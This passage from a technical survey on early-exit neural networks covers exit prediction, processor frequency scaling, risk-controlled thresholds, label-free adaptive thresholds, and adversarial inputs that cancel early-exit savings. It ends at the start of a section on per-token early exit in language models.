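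EEFP saves computation on a futile input but still returns an answer that is probably wrong. Bajpai and Hanawal (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, propose handing such inputs to an expert, either a person or a larger model. Their method, SPEED, adds a second small classifier at every layer to estimate how hard the input is. If this estimate exceeds one threshold, the network stops and passes the input to the expert. Otherwise, the ordinary exit classifier answers if its confidence exceeds another threshold. If not, the next layer runs.

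To train its hardness classifiers, SPEED averages the probability that all the exits give to each training example's correct class and labels the examples with the lowest averages as hard. These include examples on which the exits are confidently wrong, which a confidence threshold would accept. In tests on text and images, SPEED halved the error rate on the inputs that the network answered itself and ran 2.05 times as fast as the full network. These figures assume that the expert always gives the correct label. They also leave out the expert's computation, which could easily exceed the computation saved by skipping layers if the expert is a larger model.

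## Predicting the exit in advance to avoid running intermediate classifiers

The gates in QuEE and EEFP use the class probabilities at their exit, so the exit's classifier has to run before the gate can decide. An input that leaves at exit 5 has also run four earlier classifiers whose answers the network doesn't return. This adds little computation when each classifier is a single small layer, as in JEI-DNN, but many classifiers are larger. In *UniExit*, Guan, Ouyang and Zhang (2026) measured the computation of networks that run every exit classifier as a share of the original network's computation.

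| Network | Computation with every classifier |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 134% |
| MobileNetV2 | 146% |
| LLaMA 3.2-1B, a small language model, 8 exits | 249% |
| LLaMA 3.2-1B, 16 exits | 419% |

Intermediate classifiers add the most overhead in the language model because each exit scores every word in a large vocabulary, which takes about a fifth of the computation of a full run. Some systems reduce this overhead by predicting where an input will exit and running only the classifiers likely to stop it.

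### When a classifier is worth running

Leaving accuracy aside, suppose a classifier uses computation a, the input has a chance q of leaving there, and leaving would save computation R. Running the classifier pays only if

q × R > a.

If a = 0.02 and R = 0.6 of a full run, and q = 0.02, the expected saving is qR = 0.012 of a full run. This is less than a, so the network should skip the classifier. Running it would be worthwhile if q were above a/R = 0.02/0.6 ≈ 3.3%.

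R depends on where the input would otherwise leave. If the next exit is 0.05 of a full run away and will almost certainly stop the input, leaving now saves only the layers up to that exit and its classifier, so R is 0.07 and q has to exceed 29%. *Apparate* (2023), a system that adjusts its exits while in use, avoids classifiers that need more computation than the backbone layers up to the next exit.

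*Resource-Constrained Edge AI with Early Exit Prediction* (Dong, Mao and Zhang, 2022) reports measurements that show how much predicting the exit could save in a VGG-16 for CIFAR-10 with two added exits.

| Part of the network | Million FLOPs |
|---|---|
| Layers before exit 1 | 1.97 |
| Classifier 1 | 16.70 |
| Layers between the exits | 56.98 |
| Classifier 2 | 14.23 |
| Remaining layers | 274.13 |

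Classifier 1 uses over eight times as much computation as the layers before it. A lighter version rarely reached the confidence threshold, so more images went through the whole network, and it needed more computation to reach any accuracy above about 70%.

With both thresholds at 0.9, 67% of test images left at exit 1, 20% at exit 2 and 14% at the end. The average image used 79.6 million FLOPs, 76% less than the original network's 333.1 million. If the network could perfectly predict where each image would leave and run only that classifier, it would need 72.1 million. Skipping classifiers could therefore reduce the early-exit network's computation by at most 9%.

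### Scoring every exit from the raw image

Dong and colleagues designed their system for a phone or similar device that shares the work with a server. The device runs the layers up to exit 2, and the server finishes any image that does not stop at either exit. They treat the server's computing time as negligible, so they count only the device's computation. By that count, a perfect forecast would cut the average from 42.4 to 34.9 million FLOPs, or 18%.

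Their Exit Predictor is a small convolutional network that takes in the raw image before the backbone starts. It outputs a score between 0 and 1 for each early exit and uses about 0.4 million FLOPs, a fortieth of classifier 1. At each exit, the device follows these steps:

1. If the exit's score is below a prediction threshold γ, skip the classifier and run the next layers.
2. Otherwise, run the classifier, and stop if its confidence reaches the confidence threshold.
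3. If the confidence is too low, run the next layers.

Suppose γ is 0.3 at both exits and an image scores 0.08 at the first and 0.70 at the second. The device skips classifier 1 and runs classifier 2, which has a confidence of 0.93, so the image exits there. The forecast saves 16.7 million FLOPs.

To train the predictor, Dong and colleagues run the training images through the finished early-exit network and give each exit a label of 1 if its confidence reached the threshold and 0 if it didn't. The predictor's score therefore estimates q, and the break-even condition suggests a value for γ. Leaving at exit 1 saves the device 56.98 + 14.23 = 71.21 million FLOPs, so classifier 1 is worth running if its score exceeds 16.70/71.21 ≈ 0.23.

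The condition fails at exit 2, because an image that exits there avoids being sent to the server but saves the device no computation. Minimising device computation alone would therefore mean always skipping classifier 2. Dong and colleagues instead choose the thresholds that minimise device computation while sending less than 2% more images to the server.

All the scores come from the raw image, so the score for exit 2 doesn't reflect what happened at exit 1. The training images for that score also include easy ones that would have left at exit 1, so the score is probably too high for images that reach exit 2. However, a wrong forecast rarely harms accuracy. Running a classifier needlessly wastes computation, and skipping one wrongly sends the image to a later classifier, which is usually more accurate.

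Dong and colleagues tested the predictor with AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-44 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They compared it with the same early-exit networks without the predictor and with versions that had some of their filters removed. The predictor reduced computation on the device with little or no loss of accuracy, while removing filters lowered accuracy noticeably. The predictor saved less computation at lower confidence thresholds, because more images left at exit 1 and had no classifier to skip.

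They plotted the savings over ordinary early exit without giving percentages. Their counts for CIFAR-100 set an upper limit on them, because an ordinary early-exit network uses at most all the device's layers and both classifiers.

| Network | Original network, million FLOPs | Device, everything run | Device, with Exit Predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 63.3 | 14.2 | 10.5 |
| VGG-16 | 333.5 | 91.0 | 67.3 |
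| ResNet-44 | 98.5 | 52.8 | 41.7 |

The saving over ordinary early exit at these settings was therefore at most 21% to 26%, and less if any images left at exit 1. The device did 17% to 42% of the original network's computation, but the server did more work on some images.

On a Raspberry Pi 3, a small and slow computer, classifier 1 takes about 5 of the 30 milliseconds that Dong and colleagues allowed for each image. When the connection was slow, at 0.1 to 1 megabit per second, skipping classifiers left time to send more hard images to the server, which raised accuracy. On faster connections, skipping gave the same accuracy and faster answers. These results are somewhat optimistic because the researchers tuned thresholds on the test images, but a perfect forecast of the exit still did considerably better.

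### Forecasting the exit layer from an early output

Li, Lou and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive Exit* (published at AAAI 2023), predict the exit partway through the network. They train a classifier for every layer, all with the same structure, and run only a few of them on any input.

The network runs its first classifier at a starting layer L₀. It stops there if the largest class output exceeds a cut-off of β × μ, where μ is that exit's average output over the training images and β is a number the designer sets. Otherwise, it forecasts the next layer's classifier outputs by replacing each class's output with the sum of the outputs in a window around it in the list of classes. It repeats this step to forecast later layers, and the predicted exit is the first layer whose forecast exceeds its cut-off, up to a maximum distance τ. The network then runs the backbone up to that layer, followed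 by the classifier there. If the classifier's actual output is too low, the network makes a new forecast from that layer.

For example, suppose the outputs for five classes are 1, 4, 3, 1 and 1, the window is three classes wide, and the cut-off is 7 at every layer. The largest output, 4, is below the cut-off, so the input continues. The window sums are 5, 8, 8, 5 and 2, and since 8 exceeds 7, the predicted exit is the next layer. If the classes were numbered so that the same outputs were in the order 4, 1, 1, 1 and 3, the largest sum would be 6, and the predicted exit would be one layer later. The prediction is therefore partly arbitrary, because the class numbering is arbitrary. Making it takes at most a ten-millionth of the network's computation.

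Li and colleagues report that with VGG-19 and L₀ = 6, the network left at the first predicted exit over 99.8% of the time. A forecast that goes too deep also counts as a success, because later classifiers tend to be more confident, so this figure doesn't show that the forecasts found the earliest possible exit.

The tests used VGG-19 and ResNet-34 on four datasets of small images. One baseline had exits about a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the network. The other used a search to find the best fixed exit positions. All three early-exit methods had the same accuracy to the nearest percentage point, 1 to 3 points below the original network's. The table gives computation as a percentage of the original network's, at full precision.

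| Network and data | Exits at quarters | Best fixed places | Predictive Exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 59.8 | 46.9 | 46.2 |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-100 | 86.6 | 80.6 | 76.2 |
| VGG-19, SVHN | 55.6 | 56.5 | 46.8 |
| VGG-19, STL10 | 67.6 | 64.2 | 51.5 |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-10 | 28.7 | 12.1 | 7.7 |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-100 | 36.6 | 21.2 | 16.1 |
| ResNet-34, SVHN | 6.9 | 5.4 | 3.8 |
| ResNet-34, STL10 | 61.8 | 17.8 | 5.7 |

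The paper's headline saving of up to 96.2% of computation comes from ResNet-34 on SVHN, where ordinary early exit already saved 94.6%. Its other headline result, up to 12.8% less computation than ordinary early exit, comes from an 8-bit VGG-19 on STL10. There, computation fell from 64.3% to 51.5% of the original network's, a drop of 12.8 percentage points, or 20% in relative terms.

The ResNet-34 percentages are surprisingly low. With the first exit a quarter of the way through the network, an average of 6.9% is possible only if the early layers use much less computation than the rest, but most layers in a standard ResNet-34 use similar amounts. The VGG-19 results are easier to trust, but Predictive Exit's savings there come both from running fewer classifiers and from being able to stop at layers where the baselines have no exit. Li and colleagues didn't measure these effects separately.

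### Slowing the processor to match

Predicting the exit in advance can also save energy, because the processor can run more slowly when it would still finish before the next input. A processor's switching power is proportional to V²f, where V is its voltage and f its frequency, and V has to rise with f. Running at half the frequency therefore takes twice as long but uses much less energy for the same work. An ordinary early-exit network runs at full speed because the number of remaining layers is unknown.

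Predictive Exit sets the clock frequency to a fraction of the maximum, equal to the number of layers left before the predicted exit divided by the number left in the whole network. If VGG-19 predicts at layer 6 of 19 that an input will exit at layer 15, the frequency is 9/13 of the maximum. If the input does not exit at layer 15, the network may miss its deadline.

Li and colleagues calculated energy savings of up to 72.9% against the original network and up to 37.6 percentage points against the better early-exit baseline. The first figure equals the percentage drop in the graphics card's power from 218.5 watts at its highest frequency to 59.2 watts at its lowest, so the calculation seems to ignore that the layers before the forecast run at full speed. If those layers took 6/19 of the available time, the saving would be about 50%.

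Energy measurements on a Jetson TX2, a small computer for embedded devices, are better evidence. Predictive Exit with VGG-19 used 59% to 68% less energy than the original network. It used 15% less than the better early-exit baseline on CIFAR-10, 32% less on CIFAR-100 and 6% less on SVHN.

The survey *Energy-Aware Deep Learning on Resource-Constrained Hardware* (2025) describes a trade-off in when to choose the exit. Choosing it before the network starts makes energy use predictable and frequency scaling simple, but easy inputs still run to the chosen exit. Choosing it during the run adapts to each input but makes the hardware harder to control. *E4* (2025) combines early exits and frequency scaling for video, using an estimate of each frame's complexity. It reduced energy by up to 46% and processing time by up to 73% compared with a network that had neither.

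### A confident answer is not always a right one

Both systems predict whether a classifier's output will pass a threshold, not whether its answer will be right. The Exit Predictor's label and EEFP's stop label differ on three kinds of input.

| Input at exit 1 | Exit Predictor's label | EEFP's stop label |
|---|---|---|
| confident and wrong, a later exit right | 1 (will leave) | 0 (should continue) |
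| right, with low confidence | 0 (won't leave) | 1 (should stop) |
| futile, with low confidence | 0 (won't leave) | 1 (should stop) |

A perfect Exit Predictor makes the same decisions as the ordinary early-exit network, including its mistakes, but runs fewer classifiers. If the VGG-16 above has low confidence on a futile image at both exits, skipping both classifiers saves 31 million FLOPs, but the backbone still uses all 333 million of its FLOPs. Stopping at exit 1 would use 19 million.

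A designer could combine the two approaches by replacing the confidence threshold with a threshold on an error predictor's output, then training the Exit Predictor to forecast when that threshold will be met. The network would use the Exit Predictor's forecast to choose when to check the error predictor's output.

### Fewer checks in large models

The same break-even problem is more severe in language models. In *One Size Does Not Fit All*, Kaplan (2026) found that one confidence check in a 28-layer, 1.5-billion-parameter model uses about as much computation as five layers. He therefore considers more than one exit "rarely economic" and places a single exit in advance.

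Suppose a 28-layer model has an exit at layer 14, and the output step takes as much computation as 5 layers. A full run then uses 28 + 5 = 33 layers' worth of computation. A token (a word or piece of a word) that leaves early uses 14 + 5 = 19, and one that fails the check uses 19 + 14 + 5 = 38. By this count, the exit saves computation only if more than 5/19 ≈ 26% of tokens leave there. In Kaplan's tests, 96% of tokens did on arithmetic problems but only 8% on explanations in Chinese. The same exit would reduce computation by 40% on the arithmetic problems and increase it by 11% on the Chinese explanations.

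*SpecEE* (Xu, Pan et al., 2025) uses the exit layers of recent tokens to choose which layers to check. In a 32-layer Llama 2 model, about 80% of tokens exited within two layers of where one of the previous five tokens had exited, compared with 32% expected by chance. SpecEE checks those nearby layers and a few others where exits were common in earlier runs, about 10 layers in all. The model ran 1.08 times as fast as the original with a check at every layer, and 1.27 times as fast with checks at only the chosen layers.

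*DeeAD* (Hu, Guan and colleagues, 2025) applies a simpler rule to a driving model that plans a car's path. At each check, the system compares the planned path with a reference route and stops if the average distance between them is within a tolerance. If not, it checks again eight layers later when the distance is more than eight times the tolerance, four layers later when it is more than four times, two layers later when it is more than twice, and otherwise at the next layer. With a tolerance of 2 metres, the time per frame fell from 381 to 270 milliseconds. The average path error rose from 0.67 to 1.13 metres, while the collision rate stayed about the same. The comparison takes only about 0.2 milliseconds, but the system first has to decode a path from that layer's representation.

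Before each exit, UniExit uses a small network to predict only how long it would take to reach and run the next classifier, given the processor's current frequency and load. If the time budget allows, the system skips the current classifier and continues. Otherwise, it runs the classifier and returns the answer. Each input therefore runs only one classifier, which reduces the ResNet-50 figure from 134% to 101% and the LLaMA figure to 100%. UniExit met about 98% of deadlines in a test that shortened them to a quarter of their usual length. But its rule doesn't depend on the difficulty of the input, so an easy image with a generous time budget still runs through the whole network.

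## Thresholds with a guaranteed error limit, and what happens when the inputs change

A threshold that works well on held-out data may do worse on new inputs, either because the held-out set was small or because the new inputs are different. Risk control addresses the problem of a small held-out set. The designer sets a limit ε on the loss that early exits may add, and a formula picks the lowest threshold that meets the limit with a margin that depends on the size of the held-out set. Jazbec and colleagues adapted this approach to early-exit networks in 2024. It leaves the network's weights unchanged and works with any score that a gate can compare with a threshold, such as confidence or the output of an error predictor. If the score comes from an error predictor, the predictor must be trained on different examples from the ones used to set the threshold.

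### Loss against the labels and loss against the full network

The limit applies only to the extra loss from exiting early, so the full network's mistakes don't count towards it. If the held-out examples have labels, the loss for an input is the error of the returned answer minus the error of the full network's answer. If they don't, the full network's answer serves as the label, and the loss is 1 when the returned answer differs from it.

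| Returned answer | Full network's answer | Loss against the label | Loss against the full network |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 0 | 0 |
| wrong | right | 1 | 1 |
| right | wrong | −1 | 1 |
| wrong | the same wrong answer | 0 | 0 |
| wrong | a different wrong answer | 0 | 1 |

The average loss against the labels is the drop in accuracy. The loss against the full network is never smaller, so limiting it to 0.05 also limits the drop in accuracy to 5 percentage points. But this loss also counts an early exit that corrects the full network's mistake as an error, so fewer inputs can exit early.

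A designer can also limit how much exiting early worsens the reported probabilities. Jazbec and colleagues measure this with the Brier loss, the sum of squared differences between the class probabilities and the ideal output, which is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. If the probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the first class is correct, the Brier loss is 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.14.

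### Choosing the threshold

The designer runs the n held-out inputs through the whole network once. For each candidate threshold τ, say 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1, the recorded outputs show which answer the network would have returned and so give an average loss R(τ). The obvious choice is the lowest τ with R(τ) ≤ ε. Risk control on average asks for slightly more:

n/(n+1) · R(τ) + B/(n+1) ≤ ε,

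where B is the largest loss a single input can have. The formula adds one imaginary input with the worst possible loss, to stand for the next input the network will receive.

With 100 held-out examples, a loss of at most 1 and ε = 0.05, a threshold that produces k disagreements with the full network passes if (k + 1)/101 ≤ 0.05. This allows at most 4 disagreements, whereas only requiring an observed disagreement rate of at most 5% would allow 5. If thresholds of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 produce 9, 5, 4 and 1 disagreements, τ is 0.8, the lowest threshold that passes. With 1,000 examples, the limit is 49 disagreements instead of 50, so the difference soon becomes negligible as the number of examples grows. If no threshold below 1 passes, τ is 1 and the network uses its final answer.

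The loss is computed on the answer the whole network returns, after all the gates have acted. It therefore avoids two weaknesses of PCEE's accuracy tables, which are distorted by inputs that have already left and leave out the final classifier's answers.

### On average, or with high probability

The formula limits the loss averaged over all the held-out sets that the designer might have drawn, so the threshold chosen from any one set can still have a true loss above the limit. If half of all possible sets led to a threshold with a true loss of 0.02 and the other half to one with 0.08, the average would be 0.05, which would meet a limit of 0.05.

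The stronger version requires the true loss to be at most ε for at least 90% of possible held-out sets, or another share the designer chooses. For each threshold, Jazbec and colleagues compute an upper bound that the true loss exceeds for at most 10% of those sets. They then choose the lowest threshold for which the bound is below ε there and at every higher threshold.

An exact calculation for simple disagreements shows how much stricter the requirement becomes. If the true rate of disagreement were 5%, a sample of 100 would contain two or fewer disagreements 12% of the time, and one or none 4% of the time. To rule out a rate of 5% with 90% certainty, the designer can therefore accept at most one disagreement instead of four. For ε = 0.01, even zero isn't enough, because a network with a true rate of 1% has a 37% chance of producing no disagreements in 100 examples. Certifying 1% with 90%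 certainty takes at least 230 examples with no disagreements.

### Savings by task

On ImageNet, Jazbec and colleagues tested four existing early-exit networks, including MSDNet and Dynamic Perceiver. They measured savings as the reduction in the average exit layer compared with always running the full network, and repeated each test on 100 random splits into held-out and test images. The table shows the average savings across the four networks.

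| Limit ε | Loss against | Held-out images | Control on average | Control with 90% probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | labels | 100 | 61% | 46% |
| 0.05 | labels | 1,000 | 64% | 60% |
| 0.05 | full network | 100 | 51% | 38% |
| 0.05 | full network | 1,000 | 52% | 50% |
| 0.01 | labels | 100 | 47% | 0% |
| 0.01 | labels | 1,000 | 50% | 38% |
| 0.01 | full network | 100 | 34% | 0% |
| 0.01 | full network | 1,000 | 39% | 31% |

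The loss on the test images, averaged over splits, stayed within the limit in every case. This directly supports the on-average guarantee but doesn't show how often a single held-out set led to a threshold that broke the limit.

With 100 images and ε = 0.01, the on-average formula allows no net loss of correct answers, yet the networks still skipped nearly half of their layers. Early exits that correct the full network's mistakes help, because each one offsets an early exit that makes a correct answer wrong. An earlier risk-control method for language models counted these corrections as 0, so it exited later than necessary.

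The method also worked on other kinds of output. On Cityscapes, a set of street scenes in which the network labels every pixel, Jazbec and colleagues used 400 held-out images, a network with four exits and the high-probability rule. The loss was the drop in overlap between predicted and true regions. The method saved at most 10% of the computation at ε = 0.01, 34–37% at 0.05 and 53–55% at 0.1. The researchers tried nine ways of combining the pixels' confidences into one score per image, and the choice mattered mainly at the tightest limit. For image generation, the loss was the visible difference from the full network's picture, and 500 held-out examples were enough to keep it within the limit.

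### When a deeper exit is not better

Jazbec and colleagues assume that the average loss never rises from one exit to the next, which was generally true of their ImageNet networks. They infer that raising the threshold can't raise the average loss either. This doesn't quite follow, because raising the threshold affects only the inputs whose confidence lies between the old and new thresholds, and later exits could do worse on those. Suppose exit 1 is right on 72 of 100 inputs and exit 2 on 84. Among the 20 inputs with a confidence of 0.75 at exit 1, exit 1 is right on 16 and exit 2 on 14. If raising τ from 0.7 to 0.8 sends only these 20 additional inputs to exit 2, the network gets two fewer answers right.

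A second problem with the on-average formula is that its original proof covers only losses that never rise with the threshold for any single input. Without that condition, the formula can "fail arbitrarily badly", as Angelopoulos (2026) notes in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*. Early-exit networks break the condition whenever later layers turn a right answer into a wrong one, so Jazbec and colleagues replaced it with a condition on the average loss. That isn't enough either, because Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, analyse a counterexample in which the average loss never rises and the formula still fails.

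For example, there might be 100 thresholds below 1. At each, every input has an independent 10% chance of a loss of 1, while at τ = 1 the loss is always 0. With 100 held-out examples and a limit of ε = 0.05, any one threshold has a 2.4% chance of producing four or fewer losses. The chance that at least one threshold does so is 91%, so the average loss is 0.91 × 0.1 ≈ 0.09, almost twice the limit.

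In a real network, neighbouring thresholds make the same decision on nearly every input, so chance has much less effect. That is probably why the limit held in the experiments. Aldirawi and colleagues prove that for m thresholds and n held-out examples, the excess over ε is at most of the order of √(log m / n). With 100 thresholds and losses between 0 and 1, the bound is 0.18 for 100 held-out examples, 0.056 for 1,000 and 0.018 for 10,000. A cautious designer can subtract it from ε beforehand. Angelopoulos instead measures how much the loss changes when one example joins or leaves the held-out set, and corrects ε by that amount. The high-probability rule avoids the counterexample because it also checks every higher threshold, though it still requires the average loss to fall as the threshold rises.

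*Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) studied language models whose prompts contain misleading material, such as worked examples with wrong labels. The models' accuracy peaked at a middle layer and then dropped, as the later layers gave more weight to the bad examples. As a result, raising the threshold increased the average loss over some ranges and decreased it over others.

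Wynn and colleagues compare the early-exit answer with the answer the full model gives without the added material. If no exit reaches the threshold, the system discards the material and returns the full model's answer, which takes a second run. They choose the threshold with Learn-then-Test, which takes "the loss at this threshold exceeds ε" as a hypothesis for each threshold and keeps only the thresholds where a test on held-out data rejects it. The method does not assume that deeper exits are better, but it does need losses between 0 and 1. Helpful material gives losses down to −1, so they rescale the losses and the limit together, which turns ε = 0.05 into (0.05 + 1)/2 = 0.525. On nine tasks the loss stayed controlled, and the models ran over 50% faster than with the older practice of counting negative losses as 0. When deeper exits are better on average, however, Jazbec and colleagues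 found that their high-probability rule saved more computation than Learn-then-Test for the same guarantee.

### What the limit leaves out

The guarantee applies to the average over all inputs, not to each input. With ε = 0.05, an early-exit network could return the full network's answer on 95% of inputs and give a wrong answer on every input in a rare group that makes up the other 5%.

*SAFE-KD* (2026) gives somewhat finer control by setting a separate threshold at each exit to limit the error rate among the inputs that exit accepts. This limit is harder to guarantee because raising the threshold can raise the error rate. For example, if an exit accepts ten inputs including one mistake, a higher threshold might leave five inputs including the same mistake, doubling the error rate from 10% to 20%. The original on-average formula doesn't cover this case. Angelopoulos derives a correction for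 it, which should be small when the score ranks right answers above wrong ones.

With a poor score, the guarantee still holds, but the network saves less computation. Suppose a network has two exits, and the early answer differs from the final one on 20% of inputs. If the score is random, only 25% of inputs can exit early before the average loss reaches 0.05. If the score ranks the inputs perfectly, 85% can exit early: the 80% with no disagreement and another 5%.

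The limit is also relative to the full network's error, however large that error is. Jazbec and colleagues retrained the Cityscapes network on scenes from a computer game, where it did much worse and its later exits barely improved on the first. At ε = 0.05, every image then left at the first of the four exits under the threshold rule, which saved 75% of the layers.

Finally, the proofs assume that new inputs come from the same source as the held-out set. Suppose 10% of the held-out photographs were taken at night, and the early exits disagree with the full network on 2% of daytime photographs and 20% of night ones. The average disagreement rate is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.038, within a limit of 0.05. If half of the new photographs were taken at night, the average rises to 0.11, above the limit.

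If the designer knows how the mix has changed, Aldirawi and colleagues' extension of risk control can correct for it by reweighting the held-out examples. In this example, each night photograph would count 0.5/0.1 = 5 times and each daytime one 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 times. Reweighting can't help with kinds of input that the held-out set lacks. Mofakhami and colleagues point out that temperature scaling has the same weakness as their accuracy tables when the data shift, and suggest adding an "I don't know" class so the network can decline to answer.

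### Adapting the threshold without labels

*Beyond Greedy Exits* proposes a method, UAT, that keeps adjusting the threshold while the network is in use, with no correct labels. It first learns a reliability score g, which estimates how far to trust a classifier's confidence. A single linear layer, shared by all exits, computes g from the class probabilities. It trains along with the classifiers, and the loss at each exit is

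cross-entropy × (1 + g) + max(0, c − φ)².

Here φ is the share of examples with g of at least 0.5, and c is the target for that share. After the first pass through the data, c follows the exit's accuracy. Setting g to 1 adds 0.1 to the loss of an example with a cross-entropy of 0.1, but adds 2 if the cross-entropy is 2. The second term requires g to be high on some examples, so training raises g on confident right answers, where the cross-entropy is lowest.

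The gate multiplies confidence by a reliability score, g, and compares the product with the threshold. For the film-review snippet "the under-7 crowd", which is labeled negative, the classifiers gave the wrong class an average probability of 0.91. But g was 0.05, so the product was also about 0.05 and the network would have kept computing.

This product is better understood as a ranking score than as the probability that the answer is right, which is how the paper treats it. Nothing in the training loss makes g match how often the answer is right. The loss would be low if g were 0.5 on the easiest examples and 0 on the rest. Multiplying also counts the same uncertainty twice. If a calibrated classifier has a confidence of 0.8 and g is also correct at 0.8, the product is 0.64, even though the answer is right 80% of the time.

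To choose thresholds, UAT uses a multi-armed bandit algorithm, which chooses repeatedly among options whose payoffs it has to learn by trying them. The options are ten thresholds between 0.5 and 1. For each new input, the algorithm picks one, the network exits accordingly, and the threshold earns a reward:

reward = confidence × g at the exit − (ε/L) × number of layers run,

where L is the total number of layers. With ε = 0.01, a full run costs only 0.01 in reward. The next threshold is the one with the highest average reward so far plus a bonus, γ√(ln t / N), where t is the number of inputs seen, N is how often the algorithm has tried that threshold, and γ sets the size of the bonus. Suppose that after 1,000 inputs a threshold of 0.7 has an average reward of 0.80 from 600 tries, and 0.9 has an average of 0.78 from 30. With γ = 1, their totals are 0.80 + 0.11 = 0.91 and 0.78 + 0.48 = 1.26,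 so the algorithm tries 0.9 again to learn more about it.

The reward is computed only from the network's own outputs, so it needs no labels but doesn't reflect mistakes that g misses. If the network is confidently wrong on a new kind of input and g is also high, the reward is high and the algorithm keeps choosing that threshold. The paper's proof of an error limit assumes that g is accurate, and the paper acknowledges that the method depends on the quality of g.

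### How well the adaptation worked

The clearest test of changed inputs used BLIP-2, an image-captioning model trained on clean photographs. The researchers added increasing amounts of random noise to the test images. The scores below are BLEU-4, which measures overlap with human captions in runs of up to four words. Speeds relative to the full model are in brackets.

| Noise level | Full model | JEI-DNN | Risk control (Jazbec and colleagues) | UAT |
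|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 44.0 | 38.2 | 42.5 | 43.3 |
| 0.1 | 43.1 | 36.7 (1.58×) | 39.6 (1.47×) | 41.3 (1.70×) |
| 0.5 | 39.8 | 31.2 (1.68×) | 36.0 (1.54×) | 38.2 (1.77×) |
| 1.0 | 36.4 | 26.1 (1.74×) | 32.7 (1.68×) | 35.0 (1.81×) |

UAT stayed within 2 points of the full model at every noise level, while the gap for risk control grew from 1.5 points on clean images to almost 4. All three methods ran faster as the noise increased, so they were exiting earlier on images that were harder to describe. UAT therefore stayed close to the full model without running more layers on noisy images.

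NoCaps is a captioning test with many objects missing from the training data. On another measure of overlap, UAT scored 1.2 points below the full model for familiar objects and 2.1 points below for the least familiar ones, while risk control scored 2.3 and 4.6 points below. With BERT-large on six ordinary text tasks, UAT scored 0.2 to 0.6 points above the full model and ran 1.85 times as fast, while risk control scored 0.2 to 1.4 points below it and ran 1.50 times as fast.

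Much of this advantage seems to come from the reliability score rather than the adaptive threshold. The paper tested different rewards with T5-large on SAMSum, a set of dialogues to summarise. Without the reliability score g, the bandit used only confidence and the computation used by the layers, and the summaries scored 44.8 at 1.70 times the full model's speed. Risk control, with its fixed threshold, scored 46.8 at 1.68 times. With g included, UAT scored 48.1 at 1.98 times. The SAMSum inputs had not shifted, so an adaptive threshold could help little there, but the noisy-image tests don't separate the effect of the score from that of the threshold either.

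The paper also reports that every method exceeded a 1% limit on SAMSum, with UAT losing 1.5% and risk control 4.2%. These are percentages of the full model's score of 48.8, whereas ε limits the absolute drop. UAT's absolute loss was 0.7 points, or 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is within a limit of 0.01. Risk control lost 0.020, twice the limit. That doesn't refute the guarantee, which allows for an unlucky held-out set and applies only if the test data resemble that set.

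Adjusting the threshold added only about 1% to the running time. In the published experiments, each test set had the same kind of change throughout. A change partway through use would be a harder test, because the algorithm averages rewards over all inputs since the first. After a million daytime photographs, it would adjust slowly when night ones began to arrive.

### Inputs altered to cancel the savings

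An attacker can also change inputs to make the network run slowly. In *A Panda?*, Hong, Kaya and colleagues (2020) showed that alterations too small for people to notice can stop nearly every image from exiting early. They scored how well a network uses its exits on a scale from 0, when every input runs through the whole network, to almost 1, when nearly all leave at the first exit. On CIFAR-10, the alterations lowered the score from 0.89 to 0.06 for an MSDNet and from 0.77 to 0.01 for a VGG-16.

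Accuracy usually collapsed as well, but not always. With one variant, VGG-16 still classified 81% of images correctly, compared with 88% normally, even though almost no images exited early. Someone who monitored only accuracy could easily miss the attack. Alterations designed only to cause wrong answers mostly made images exit sooner, because the early classifiers were confident in their wrong answers.

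The damage is greater when a small device runs the first layers and a server runs the rest. An MSDNet split this way normally sent 5% of CIFAR-10 images and 67% of Tiny ImageNet images to the server. With altered images, it sent 96% and nearly 100%, and the average time per image rose from 0.5 and 7.4 milliseconds to about 11. These figures assume an attacker who knows the network completely. Images altered for an MSDNet still slowed a VGG-16, but lowered its measure only from 0.77 to 0.63. A single alteration reused on every image lowered the MSDNet's measure only from 0.89 to 0.85.

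Risk control doesn't protect against this, because it limits only the loss. An image that runs to the end gets the full network's answer and adds no loss, however much computation it wastes.

Adversarial training, which includes altered images in the training data, helped only partly. It raised the VGG-16's savings measure on attacked images from 0.01 to about 0.32, but on ordinary images it lowered the measure from 0.77 to between 0.53 and 0.61 and accuracy from 89% to 72%. Training only on images altered to slow the network preserved more of the savings, with a measure of 0.74 on ordinary images and 0.44 on attacked ones, but left the network vulnerable to alterations that cause wrong answers. Hong and colleagues suggest flagging users whose inputs skip the early exits unusually often.

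The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that adversarial training has also failed in language models with several exits, while cleaning suspicious inputs before they reach the model has worked comparatively well. The survey also recommends work budgets, which cap how much work may enter a compute-heavy stage. An early-exit system could cap the share of inputs that may continue past a certain exit, although some genuinely hard inputs would then get an early and probably worse answer.

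Gu and colleagues stress that whether an attack causes a failure depends on the system's spare capacity. An early-exit network never does more than one full run plus its added classifiers, so a server with enough capacity for full runs would lose only the savings from early exits. But a server with just enough capacity for an average of 43% of a full run would need more than twice as much during an attack.

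## Language models that stop early on each token

An image classifier makes one prediction per input, but a language model makes one for every token it generates. It runs all its layers on the text so far and computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, which has about 32,000 entries in Llama 2. It then picks the most probable token or samples one according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs again, so a 200-token answer takes 200 runs.

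Many tokens are easy to predict. A few layers are probably enough to predict "America" after "the United States of", while the first word of a new sentence may need the whole network. A gate can therefore set the exit layer separately for each token. *Accelerating Large Language Model Inference via Early-Exiting Algorithms* (2025) traces this idea to work from 2020 by Elbayad and colleagues.

### Predicting agreement with the full model

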